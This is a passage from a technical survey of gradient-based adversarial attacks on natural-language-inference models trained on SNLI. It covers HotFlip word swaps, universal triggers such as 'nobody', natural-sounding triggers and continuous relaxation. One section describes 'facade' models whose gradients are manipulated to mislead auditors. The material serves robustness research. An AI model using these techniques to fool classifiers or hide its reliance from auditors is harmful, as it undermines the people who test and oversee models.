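| before training | −0.0004 | −0.0098 |
| after training, first result | −0.0012 | −0.3675 |
| after training, second result | −0.0379 | −0.4191 |

The actual changes were between 11 and about 300 times as large as predicted. Part of the gap may arise because the formula leaves out the term for the original word, $e_a^\top g$.

An attacker can use the gradient to choose word swaps even if it misestimates the size of each swap's effect, as long as it ranks the swaps correctly. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true ranking for models that retrieve documents. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. This report has no comparable figure for SNLI models, but the result supports using a shortlist rather than a single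 top candidate.

Many attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements and then run the model on each one. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the approximation "imperfect" and tests the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each position. For an eight-token hypothesis, this takes 400 runs instead of 240,000.

How the attacker spreads these runs over the sentence also matters. Some later versions of HotFlip pick one position at random and test candidates only there. Su and colleagues took the top five candidates at each of 30 positions, 150 in all. In one of their tests, this shortlist contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, while 150 candidates at a single random position contained it less than 13% of the time.

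Strict filters reduce the gradient's advantage. If they leave 50 allowed replacements per word, an eight-word hypothesis has only 400 single-word swaps, and the attacker can test them all without a gradient. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT model trained on SNLI, scoring every candidate by running the model. Successful attacks took between 7 and 77 queries on average, depending on where the replacements came from. The gradient saves the most model runs when the whole vocabulary is open, or when the attacker has to repeat the search for many thousands of pairs.

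### More than one replacement

If one replacement is not enough, the attacker can use greedy search, which makes the best single replacement, computes a new gradient on the edited pair and repeats until the model errs or the attacker reaches a limit of $r$ replacements. The new gradient is necessary because replacing one word affects the gradient at every other position.

Beam search keeps several edited versions at each step instead of one. From each version it ranks all possible next swaps, puts the results into a common pool and keeps the best $b$, the beam width. Greedy search is the case $b = 1$. For a sequence of three changes $c_1, c_2, c_3$, HotFlip adds up the estimates:

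$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2, c_3) = \frac{\partial L(x_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial L(x_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial L(x_2)}{\partial c_3}$$

where $x_0$ is the original input, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the input after the first and second change. The errors of the three estimates add up as well. But the forward pass that precedes each new gradient also yields the true loss of the edited pair, so the attacker can rank the surviving versions by their true loss at no extra cost.

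With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ replacements, this search needs $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. An exhaustive search, which runs the model on every swap at every step, needs $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes for $L$ positions and a vocabulary of $|V|$ words. For a beam of five, three replacements, eight positions and 30,000 words, the gradient search needs about 15 forward and 15 backward passes, while the exhaustive search needs about 3.6 million forward passes. Testing a shortlist of candidates adds more forward passes to the gradient search.

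*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured how wider beams affect attacks on a character-level detector of toxic comments. Its HotFlip+ method uses the gradient to discard weak candidates and runs the detector on the rest, because the gradient-based estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct".

| Search | Characters changed per comment | Same, without the hardest 15% of comments | Time per comment, relative to greedy |
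|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+, beam of 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

The hardest comments mostly repeat the same profanity many times. On the others, a wider beam made almost no difference, but testing candidates by running the detector reduced the number of changes by about a quarter.

SNLI pairs resemble the easier comments because they are short and one or two swaps often suffice. Yoo and colleagues compared beam widths on SNLI using replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings, again scoring all candidates by running BERT. Greedy search succeeded on 87.3% of pairs with an average of 77 queries, a beam of four on 89.2% with 97, and a beam of eight on 89.4% with 125. For an SNLI attack, a larger shortlist is probably a better use of computing time than a wide beam.

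Both kinds of search build an edit one step at a time, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that this can miss combined effects such as double negatives. Changing "Every man is awake" to "No man is asleep" preserves the meaning but takes two swaps, and either swap alone produces a sentence incompatible with the original. An attack that requires every intermediate sentence to keep the label would therefore never reach the second sentence from the first.

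Some attacks save time by choosing the position first and then the new word. They choose the position with the largest gradient, assuming the model is most sensitive there. On SNLI with HowNet replacements, Yoo and colleagues succeeded on 68.4% of pairs when they went through the words from largest gradient to smallest, but on 82.6% when they used a random order. With two other sources of replacements, the gradient order was better by less than a percentage point. A large gradient means the loss would rise quickly in some direction, but there may be no allowed word in that direction. The HotFlip score avoids this problem because it ranks actual words.

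HotFlip can also estimate the effect of inserting a character. It treats the insertion as a chain of flips, since every later character in the word moves one place to the right. It divides the total score by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips, so that long chains do not score higher just because of their length. Inserting a whole word would shift the rest of the sentence in the same way, but the estimate would probably be poor because the embedding at every later position would change by a large amount.

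### Words in several pieces

The method applies directly to models with one GloVe vector per word, but the word pieces of BERT and ELECTRA complicate it. For example, BERT's tokeniser splits "midlife" into "mid" and "life", each with its own embedding and gradient. HotFlip can swap one piece and leave the other, which may produce a different word or no word at all. It can also replace a whole word with a fragment. In an attack on a BERT sentiment classifier, it inserted the fragment "coli" into the phrase "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis".

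The score requires the number of token positions to stay constant. If the new word has more tokens than the old one, the attacker has no gradient for some of their positions. The simplest remedy is to allow only swaps between single-token words, though this excludes many rarer words.

To replace a word that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, an attacker has to consider combinations of replacement pieces. In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues take $K$ candidates for each of $t$ pieces, which makes $K^t$ combinations, and choose among them by their probability under a language model. Ten candidates for each of three pieces give 1,000 combinations. Adding up the pieces' HotFlip scores would rank these quickly, but the sum leaves out how the pieces affect one another. The attacker should also convert the result to text and tokenise it again, because the tokeniser may divide the new word differently.

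### HotFlip on whole words

HotFlip was much weaker on words than on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a convolutional network that classifies film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They also excluded stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and swaps between forms of the same word. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences the network had classified correctly.

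In one example, the original sentence was "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" caused the network to misclassify it, although the sentence is still a complaint. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

The low success rate is due to the filters as well as the network. Changing a character usually creates a string outside the vocabulary, and the character-level model may give it an embedding far from the original word's. For instance, a reader would see "loral" as a typo for "local", but its nearest words in the model's embedding space included "moral" and "coral". The word-level filters exclude most changes this large in the embedding. The result also comes from sentiment analysis, not SNLI, and it predates attacks on transformers, which have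 much higher published success rates.

### Gradients that mislead

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that a developer can also make gradients unhelpful on purpose, by altering a model so that its gradients point to unimportant words while its answers stay almost the same. A developer might do this to hide from an auditor which words the model relies on.

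They started from a BERT fine-tuned on SNLI and trained a smaller transformer, the "facade", to go with it. The merged model adds the two networks' scores for each label:

$$\tilde{s}_k(x) = s_k^{\text{original}}(x) + s_k^{\text{facade}}(x)$$

The facade gives all three labels nearly the same score, so it hardly affects the prediction. But its scores change sharply with tiny changes to certain embeddings, and its gradient is much larger than the original model's. A function's values can vary little even where its slope is steep. For example, $0.01\sin(1000z)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Since words are isolated points in the embedding space, the facade can be steep at every word while its scores differ little from one word to another.

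To train the facade, Wang and colleagues define the attribution of position $i$ as its share of the total gradient signal:

$$a_i = \frac{|g_i^\top e_i|}{\sum_j |g_j^\top e_j|}$$

The gradient here is that of the loss on the model's own prediction. If $A$ is the set of positions that should look important, training minimises

$$-\lambda \sum_{i \in A} a_i - \mathbb{H}(p_{\text{facade}})$$

with $\lambda = 1000$. The first term rewards attribution on the chosen positions. The second contains the entropy $\mathbb{H}$ of the facade's label probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. In one version the chosen position was the first word of the premise, and in another it was every stop word in the pair.

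On SNLI, the merged models gave the same answer as the original for 98% of pairs. The table shows their validation accuracy and how often a targeted word received the highest attribution. "Plain gradient" uses the formula above, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one.

| Model | Accuracy | Targeted word ranked first, plain gradient | Targeted word ranked first, Integrated Gradients |
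|---|---|---|---|
| original, first word | 90.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| merged, first word | 90.5% | 98.3% | 2.5% |
| original, stop words | 90.7% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| merged, stop words | 90.4% | 79.2% | 3.9% |

Wang and colleagues also tested input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest attribution as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words are supposed to be the ones that matter. When they reduced the premises, only stop words remained in 2.7% of cases with the original model and 33.9% with the merged one.

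HotFlip needed more swaps to change the merged model's answers. When Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original BERT to have small gradients, the average rose to 5.5 swaps on a sample of 1,000 SNLI pairs. This is weaker evidence than the attribution results, because on SNLI Wang and colleagues let HotFlip change only stop words in the premise. They did not test whether the facade would protect the content words of the hypothesis, where attacks do most damage. Their version of HotFlip also chose positions by the length of the gradient, which a facade can easily exploit.

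The design suggests that an attacker could detect such a model by comparing HotFlip scores with the measured change in loss. The scores would predict large rises in the loss for swaps of words like "the", but running the model on those swaps would show almost no change. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. It has to use whole word swaps, because the gradient is accurate for tiny shifts of the embedding and testing those would only confirm it. Running the model on a shortlist of candidates protects the attacker only partially, since this can rule out useless candidates but a misleading gradient may keep every useful one off the list.

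Disagreement between methods is another warning sign. Integrated Gradients computes a sum that approximates the difference in the model's output between the two ends of its path. The facade contributes very little to that difference, but it can still mislead the method. After the extra fine-tuning, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences for the sentiment classifier, up from 2.2%. Methods that use only the model's outputs are unaffected by misleading gradients, and Wang and colleagues recommend combining several methods that differ as much as possible. If a gradient attack on an SNLI model fails, the tester should try a search without gradients before calling the model robust.

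Inspecting the weights may not reveal the facade. Wang and colleagues merge the two networks layer by layer into one that has the same size as the standard BERT-large and runs on the same code. A developer can then reorder the rows and columns of the weight matrices and add a little noise to hide the merge. Further fine-tuning might remove the facade, but it would also change the original network, so a change in the gradient would not prove tampering.

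## Finding one word that misleads the model on every pair

HotFlip searches for a new edit for each pair, whereas a universal trigger is one fixed word or phrase that causes errors when an attacker adds it to any pair of a given class. Wallace and colleagues found single-word triggers for SNLI models. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis lowers ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. An attacker needs a model and its gradients to find such a word, but can then use it without either. Triggers also help diagnose models, because an error that recurs on thousands of unrelated pairs cannot come from the details of any one pair.

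### The objective and the search

Take a set $D$ of pairs with the same gold label, and a wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. Let $w \oplus x$ stand for the pair $x$ with the word $w$ in front of its hypothesis. The attacker looks for the word in the vocabulary $V$ that minimises the average loss on the wanted label:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in V}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} L(\theta,\; w \oplus x,\; t)$$

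This is the loss of an ordinary targeted attack, averaged over all pairs in a class. A trigger can also have several words, and the search then runs over sequences. Longer triggers are more effective but easier to notice. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues used a single word.

The search begins with a placeholder at the trigger's position:

1. Put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of pairs with the same gold label.
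2. Run the model forwards and backwards, and average the gradient at the trigger's position over the batch.
3. Compute the HotFlip score of every word in the vocabulary from this average gradient, and keep the 40 words with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
4. Put each of the 40 in place of the current trigger, run the model on the batch, and keep the word with the lowest average loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new word and another batch, until the trigger stops changing.

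Step 4 matters because "the" is far from most useful triggers, which makes the first-order estimate poor. On a sentiment classifier with five trigger words, Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved the attack. Keeping several triggers in a beam improved attacks on classifiers little or not at all, so they used a beam of one on SNLI. Starting from the word closest to the average of all embeddings worked about as well as starting from "the", and random restarts ended at similar losses, which suggests that many effective triggers exist.

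Aiming at a wrong label also avoids the shrinking gradient that hampers untargeted attacks on confident models. Suppose the model gives entailment a probability of 99% and the attacker wants "contradiction". The factor $p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=t]$ is then close to 1 for entailment and close to −1 for contradiction, so the gradient does not shrink. It shrinks only when the model is nearly certain of "contradiction", so pairs that the current trigger has already flipped decisively add little to the average, and the search concentrates on the rest.

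### Why averaging favours words that ignore the premise

If $g_b$ is the gradient at the trigger's position in pair $b$ of a batch of $B$ pairs, and $\bar g$ is the average of these gradients, the score of a word $w$ is

$$(e_w - e_{\text{the}})^\top \bar g \;=\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(e_w - e_{\text{the}})^\top g_b$$

A word's score is thus the mean of its scores on the individual pairs. In the following example, with invented numbers, the attacker wants the model to predict "contradiction" on four entailment pairs. A negative number is a predicted fall in the loss on that label.

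| Trigger | Guitarist on a stage | Soccer match on grass | Swimmers in an indoor pool | Customer at a street stall | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indoors | 0.3 | −2.4 | 0.4 | −2.1 | −0.95 |
| nobody | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.55 |

An attacker targeting only the soccer match or only the street stall would choose "indoors", which works better than "nobody" on both pairs. But "indoors" doesn't help when the premise is set indoors, so "nobody" has the better average. Averaging lowers the scores of words whose effect depends on the premise, so the highest-ranked words are those that push the model towards the same label in nearly every pair.

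Averaging can only find such words if the model already reacts to them. SNLI models react to many, largely because of annotation artifacts, and an experiment without any real data shows how little the premise contributes. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) first made artificial pairs, starting from a premise and a hypothesis that consisted only of "the". They used the HotFlip score to choose replacement words until the model predicted the chosen label with high confidence. The results are gibberish, such as an entailment premise that begins "gecko robed abroad teetotalers". They then ran the trigger search on about 400 of these artificial pairs instead of the 9,000 real pairs the usual method needs.

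The search on gibberish again found "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy on real entailment pairs from about 91% to 0.06%. When Singla and colleagues generated only hypotheses, the search returned "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which cut ESIM's accuracy to 0.7% or less. A search without sensible premises still found an effective trigger, which suggests that the right trigger doesn't depend on the premises.

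### Results on SNLI

Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of ESIM and decomposable attention, both with GloVe vectors. The model they held out was a decomposable attention model with vectors from ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in every context. The three models' overall accuracies were 86.8%, 84.7% and 86.4%. They chose triggers on SNLI's development pairs and measured the damage on its test pairs. For each gold label they report five words, some of which appear here with the accuracy that remains:

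| Gold label | Trigger | ESIM | Decomposable attention | With ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| | average change, five words | −88.69 | −88.96 | −90.25 |
| neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| | sleeping | 6.06% | 15.84% | 28.86% |
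| | average change, five words | −80.85 | −63.66 | −64.07 |
| contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |
| | inspiring | 78.00% | 65.83% | 70.56% |
| | average change, five words | −8.02 | −18.17 | −19.42 |

The remaining entailment triggers were "never", "sad" and "scared", and none of the five left any model with more than 1.51% accuracy on entailment pairs. On neutral pairs, accuracy was nearly zero only for ESIM, although Wallace and colleagues describe it that way overall. The other two models labelled between 8% and 29% of neutral pairs correctly, depending on the word. The attack mostly fails on contradiction pairs, probably because many of their hypotheses already contain words that reveal the label.

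For decomposable attention, Wallace and colleagues also report which wrong answers the model gave. The trigger "nobody" made it label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions, while "championship" made it label 98.40% of them as neutral. So an attacker can choose which wrong label the model gives, unless that label is entailment. On contradiction pairs, nearly all the errors were "neutral", and no trigger in the list made the model answer "entailment" on more than 2.87% of these pairs.

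*Universal Adversarial Triggers* repeated the one-word search in 2026 for all six combinations of gold and target label. It also tested an older gradient method, which takes a small step along the average gradient and then picks the word with the nearest embedding. The accuracies are on development pairs.

| Gold label → wanted label | Before | HotFlip-style trigger | After | Nearest-word trigger | After |
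|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment → contradiction | 91.0% | mars | 0.1% | nobody | 0.1% |
| entailment → neutral | 91.0% | joyously | below 0.1% | no | 0.2% |
| neutral → contradiction | 88.1% | cats | 2.6% | cat | 0.5% |
| neutral → entailment | 88.1% | mars | 1.4% | mars | 1.4% |
| contradiction → neutral | 79.5% | joyously | 59.5% | anxiously | 66.0% |
| contradiction → entailment | 79.5% | amusing | 66.1% | touching | 66.7% |

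The two methods reach similar results, although Wallace and colleagues found that the HotFlip score reaches them faster. Guessing a word is less reliable. In the same experiments, the hand-picked word "spaghetti" was meant to push the model's predictions on contradiction pairs towards "neutral", but it raised accuracy on those pairs from 79.5% to 89.7%.

In the fourth row, "Mars" leaves few neutral pairs with the right label, but it is also the trigger that turns entailment into contradiction. The model most likely labels the neutral pairs as contradictions too. If so, the attack lowered accuracy without producing the target label, which can't be seen from accuracy alone because it counts all wrong labels the same.

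### Transfer to other models

The ELMo model lost more accuracy than either attacked model on entailment and contradiction pairs, though the search did not use it. On neutral pairs it lost about as much as the GloVe version of decomposable attention and less than ESIM. The ELMo model shares its architecture with one of the attacked models and its training data with both, so this is transfer between closely related models.

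Averaging gradients over two models probably helps, as averaging over pairs does, because a word that exploits a quirk of one network scores worse than a word that works on both. Wallace and colleagues did not test this on SNLI, but on reading comprehension, adding a second model to the search improved transfer for three of the four question types.

A single trigger can still fail to transfer to another model. Singla and colleagues built triggers using only ESIM and tested them on a decomposable attention model. On entailment pairs, "nobody" reduced the decomposable attention model's accuracy to 0.18%, but "whatsoever" reduced it only to 43%, compared with 0.6% for ESIM. On neutral pairs, "orangutan" reduced ESIM's accuracy to 12% and the decomposable attention model's only to 75%.

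Transformers split words differently from ESIM, but this is no obstacle, because the attacker passes on the trigger as text. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* took triggers found on ESIM, including "nobody", "cats" and "joyously", and put them in front of hypotheses from SNLI's validation set. These are the results for the small ELECTRA:

| Gold label | Without trigger | With ESIM's triggers | Most frequent wrong answer with triggers |
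|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 90.23% | 25.78% | contradiction (41.29%) |
| neutral | 86.70% | 25.76% | contradiction (73.61%) |
| contradiction | 91.06% | 83.63% | neutral (15.76%) |

About a quarter of ELECTRA's answers on entailment pairs stay the same when a trigger word is added, compared with almost none for Wallace and colleagues' three models. This comparison makes ELECTRA look somewhat more robust than it is, because its figures come from a mixture of trigger words, some weaker than "nobody", and the search for those words never used ELECTRA's gradients.

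There is less evidence on recent language models, and it comes from another corpus. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, tested Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama on RTE, a small inference corpus with two labels. The models were not fine-tuned for the task and answered prompts in words. A four-token trigger built on Qwen2, following Wallace and colleagues, lowered that model's accuracy of 83% by one point and did not change the accuracy of the other two.

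This result does not show that newer models are immune. Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama started at 57%, close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. The search also had to find one trigger that worked on five tasks at once. Soor and colleagues describe their version of the older attack as moving the embedding and then taking the nearest token, the slower variant that Wallace and colleagues had set aside. Soor and colleagues' own method, which optimises token probabilities, lowered the same three models' accuracy on RTE by 6, 14 and 9 points.

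How the models were trained may matter more than their age. A fine-tuned SNLI model has learned from half a million pairs which hypothesis words go with which label, and an attacker can exploit that with one word. A model that answers from a prompt has had no such training on RTE, so an attacker has less reason to expect a word like "nobody" to determine its answer.

### Triggers that read like English

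A reader can easily spot "nobody" in front of a complete sentence, or a longer trigger from the same search, such as "alien spacecraft nothing eat no". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for triggers that could pass for normal text. They searched the input space of a text generator instead of the vocabulary, so that every candidate was text the generator would write.

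Their generator is an adversarially regularised autoencoder trained on a billion words of text. One network turns a random noise vector $n$ into a second vector, and a decoder turns that into a sequence of words. Song and colleagues put the words in front of the hypotheses, measure ESIM's loss on the gold label, and compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the noise vector. Because the decoder picks discrete words, they need a continuous relaxation similar to Gumbel-softmax to carry the gradient through it. Each step is

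$$n_{k+1} = \Pi\left[\,n_k + \eta\,\nabla_n L\,\right]$$

The step raises the loss, so the attack is untargeted. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the vector within a distance of 10 of its starting point $n_0$. Without this limit, the search can reach noise vectors unlike any used to train the generator, and the generator's output becomes garbled.

Song and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starts. They then picked the phrase with the lowest value of $m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$, where $m_1$ is ESIM's accuracy under attack and $m_2$ is the phrase's average loss per token under the language model GPT-2, a measure of how unusual the wording is. Producing a trigger for SNLI took about 27 minutes on one graphics card.

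These are the eight-word triggers and ESIM's test accuracy with them. The baseline is Wallace and colleagues' search, also with eight words.

| Gold label | No trigger | Natural trigger | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 89.76% | some black women taking the photo last month | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| neutral | 86.52% | the man drowned in hospital and died in | 3.26% | 0.00% |
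| contradiction | 79.83% | they are helping for training achievement for a | 26.78% | 23.02% |

The baseline's 23.02% on contradiction pairs looks inconsistent with the one-word attack, which left ESIM with more than 73%. Most of the difference comes from the length of the trigger:

| Trigger length | Baseline, contradiction pairs | Natural trigger, contradiction pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 47.20% | 54.56% |
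| 5 words | 13.44% | 40.07% |
| 8 words | 23.02% | 26.78% |

Several words can push the model toward the same label, and together they can change its prediction on a hypothesis where a single word does not. The baseline's eight-word trigger, "human humans initiate accomplishment energies near objects near", is less effective than the five-word one, most likely because the search found a poor combination.

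The networks also differ. Before the attack, Song and colleagues' ESIM has an accuracy of 79.83% on contradiction pairs, and Wallace and colleagues' has 86.31%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* appears to have attacked the same network as Song and colleagues, since the development accuracies match for all three labels. In that attack, a single word lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs to 59.5%. The weaker network therefore explains part of the gap, and the extra words explain the rest.

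Song and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge how natural the phrases were, collecting five judgements for each item. When workers compared two triggers without any other text, 77.78% chose the one from Song and colleagues as more natural and 10.93% chose the baseline's. When the triggers were placed before real text, the figures were 61.16% and 21.69%. Other workers, who saw one text at a time, rated as natural 44.27% of texts with a trigger from Song and colleagues, 22.84% of those with a baseline trigger and 83.11% of unaltered texts. The paper does not separate the SNLI ratings from those for film reviews.

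The triggers are therefore much less conspicuous than the baseline's, though people still judged about half of the attacked texts unnatural. The trigger "They are helping for training achievement for a" is poor English, and it runs into the first word of the hypothesis. The SNLI triggers were nevertheless more predictable to GPT-2 than SNLI's own hypotheses. Song and colleagues tested transfer only on film reviews, where triggers built on an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

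### Whether a triggered pair has a correct label

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* gives the premise "A woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor" and the hypothesis "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". Without "nobody", the premise entails the hypothesis. With it, ELECTRA answers "contradiction", which the attack counts as an error.

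It is hard to say what ELECTRA got wrong. The string is ungrammatical, so it may have no correct label. The most obvious corrected reading is that nobody makes a purchase, which the premise contradicts, so ELECTRA would be right. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same difficulty with a model that checks factual claims. The thesis found that the strongest triggers were often negations such as "not", "neither" and "nowhere", which change the claim so that the label the attacker wanted becomes the correct one.

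Wallace and colleagues score every triggered pair against its original gold label and report no human labels for the altered pairs. How much the objection weakens their result depends on the gold label. For four triggers, the next table compares the label that would be correct under the most natural reading with decomposable attention's answers.

| Old gold label | Trigger | Likely reading | Correct label on that reading | Model's answers |
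|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | nobody | the hypothesis is denied | contradiction | contradiction 99.43% |
| entailment | sad | the person is sad | neutral, if the premise mentions no mood | neutral 94.19% |
| neutral | nobody | the hypothesis is denied | neutral | contradiction 91.54% |
| contradiction | joyously | the action is joyful | contradiction | contradiction 70.93%, neutral 29.04% |

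When "nobody" is added to the hypothesis of an entailment pair, the model answers much as a careful reader would. The fall in accuracy from about 90% to almost nothing, the experiment's most quoted result, is therefore the weakest evidence of a fault. The errors on neutral pairs are stronger evidence. If a premise leaves open whether two men are laughing at cats, denying that they are should still be neutral. The model answers "contradiction" anyway, which suggests that it reacts to the word without working out what is being denied. This argument assumes that "nobody" only denies the hypothesis. If it is read as saying that no people are present, it contradicts any premise that mentions a person.

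The attack is most clearly valid on contradiction pairs, because adding a detail to a false hypothesis leaves it false. For example, the hypothesis that a person joyously falls through the ionosphere contradicts the premise as much as the same hypothesis without "joyously". Nearly all of the 8 to 19 points lost on these pairs are real errors, but the loss is much smaller than one would expect from the headline figures.

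More natural wording makes the problem worse for entailment. One of Song and colleagues' five-word triggers, "a man stabbed his son", reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.03%. Adding it before "a woman makes a purchase" introduces a crime that isn't in the premise, so "entailment" is no longer the correct answer. The raters judged only whether the text was natural, not which label was correct. But a contradicted hypothesis stays contradicted whatever claim precedes it, provided the reader takes both claims together. ESIM's fall from 79.83% to 26.78% on contradiction pairs is therefore better evidence of a fault than its fall to nearly zero on entailment pairs.

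If a triggered hypothesis instead means nothing at all, it has no correct label, so none of the accuracies counts errors. The experiment still measures how much the model relies on the trigger. SNLI models must return one of three labels even when the input makes no sense, and with the trigger added they almost always return the same one. That one word decides the answer for more than 99% of entailment pairs, whatever the other words in both sentences are.

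Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack*, avoid most of the difficulty by replacing the original hypothesis with a fixed string. They then count the premises that the model classifies as entailing it. Their search is a variant of the one above that starts from a real hypothesis and considers 20 candidates per position. They ran it on the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI, and it returned 500 five-word strings for each model.

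On average, every model labeled these strings as entailed by more than 79% of premises. For the large RoBERTa trained on SNLI, "a exceeds lowly herein1974" reached 100%. Lin and colleagues estimated each rate from 256 randomly chosen premises. They argue that such answers must be wrong because no string follows from every premise. A sentence that is always true does, but these strings are nonsense, so "entailment" is the wrong label whether a reader would call them neutral or refuse to label them.

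The result also shows that although single words fail to produce "entailment", a gradient search that can rewrite the whole hypothesis finds strings that strong transformers classify as entailed by almost any premise. But this replaces the original SNLI hypothesis, so the success rates are not comparable with those of a one-word trigger.

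## Optimising word probabilities instead of single swaps

HotFlip computes a gradient at a real sentence and then swaps in another word, whose embedding is often too far away for the gradient to predict the effect reliably. Continuous relaxation lets the attacker take many small steps instead. Each position gets a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the model receives the probability-weighted average of the word embeddings. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities until the model makes a wrong prediction. The attacker then has to turn the probabilities back into words, which is the difficult part.

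### Averaging embeddings

Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability of word $j$ at position $i$. In place of one word's embedding, the model receives

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e_j$$

If one word has all the probability, the weighted average of the embeddings is that word's embedding. A transformer can take the average as input without modification, because looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. To keep the probabilities positive and summing to one, the attacker computes them by applying a softmax to unrestricted numbers $\Theta_{ij}$ and adjusts those numbers. For an eight-token hypothesis and a vocabulary of 30,000, $\Theta$ has 240,000 entries.

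The chain rule shows how this relates to HotFlip. If $g_i$ is the input gradient at position $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta_{ij}} = \pi_{ij}\,\bigl(e_j - e(\pi_i)\bigr)^\top g_i$$

When nearly all the probability is on the original word, $e(\pi_i)$ is close to that word's embedding, and the factor after $\pi_{ij}$ is nearly the HotFlip score for swapping in word $j$. The first step therefore uses the same information as HotFlip. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new mixture and adjusts all positions together, repeating this perhaps a hundred times. This can find two edits that help only in combination.

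### A mixture that matches no word

Suppose the premise is "A man is sitting on a sofa", the hypothesis is "A man is sitting on a couch", and the attacker considers replacing "couch" with "settee". The correct label is entailment with either word. In this invented example, the embeddings have one dimension, with "couch" at −1 and "settee" at +1, and the loss at a point $z$ is $1.5 - 1.3z^2$.

| Probability of "settee" | Averaged embedding | Loss | Model's probability for entailment |
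|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 25% | −0.5 | 1.18 | 31% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.18 | 31% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.20 | 82% |

The model classifies both real words correctly and all three mixtures incorrectly. An attacker who starts near "couch" and follows the gradient stops at the even mixture, where the loss is 1.5. The loss drops back to 0.2 when the attacker replaces the mixture with either real word, so the attack fails. HotFlip also does badly here. It multiplies the slope at "couch" (2.6) by the distance to "settee" (2) and predicts that the loss will rise by 5.2, but the actual change is zero.

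Gaiński and Bałazy (2023) observed this gap on real text in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*. They compared several attacks on film reviews, including a naive one that optimises the word probabilities and then converts all positions to words at once. The naive attack came closest to its objective while it worked with mixtures of words, but it lost most of that progress in the conversion.

One remedy is to penalise mixtures. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, ran a relaxation on SNLI that allows each word to mix only with its listed substitutes. For a sentence of $n$ words, they maximise

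$$L - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{H}(\pi_i)$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}$ is zero for a single word and 0.69 for an even mixture of two, so a larger $\alpha$ pushes the search towards single words. If $\alpha$ is too large, the search can't find damaging edits. Dong and colleagues use this search to train models, which can learn from mixtures directly, but an attacker would have to convert the result into text.

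### GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA). It optimises $\Theta$ so that sentences drawn at random from the probabilities are likely to fool the model. Each position starts with a value of 12 or 15 for the original token and zero for all others. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token about 84% or 99% of the probability.

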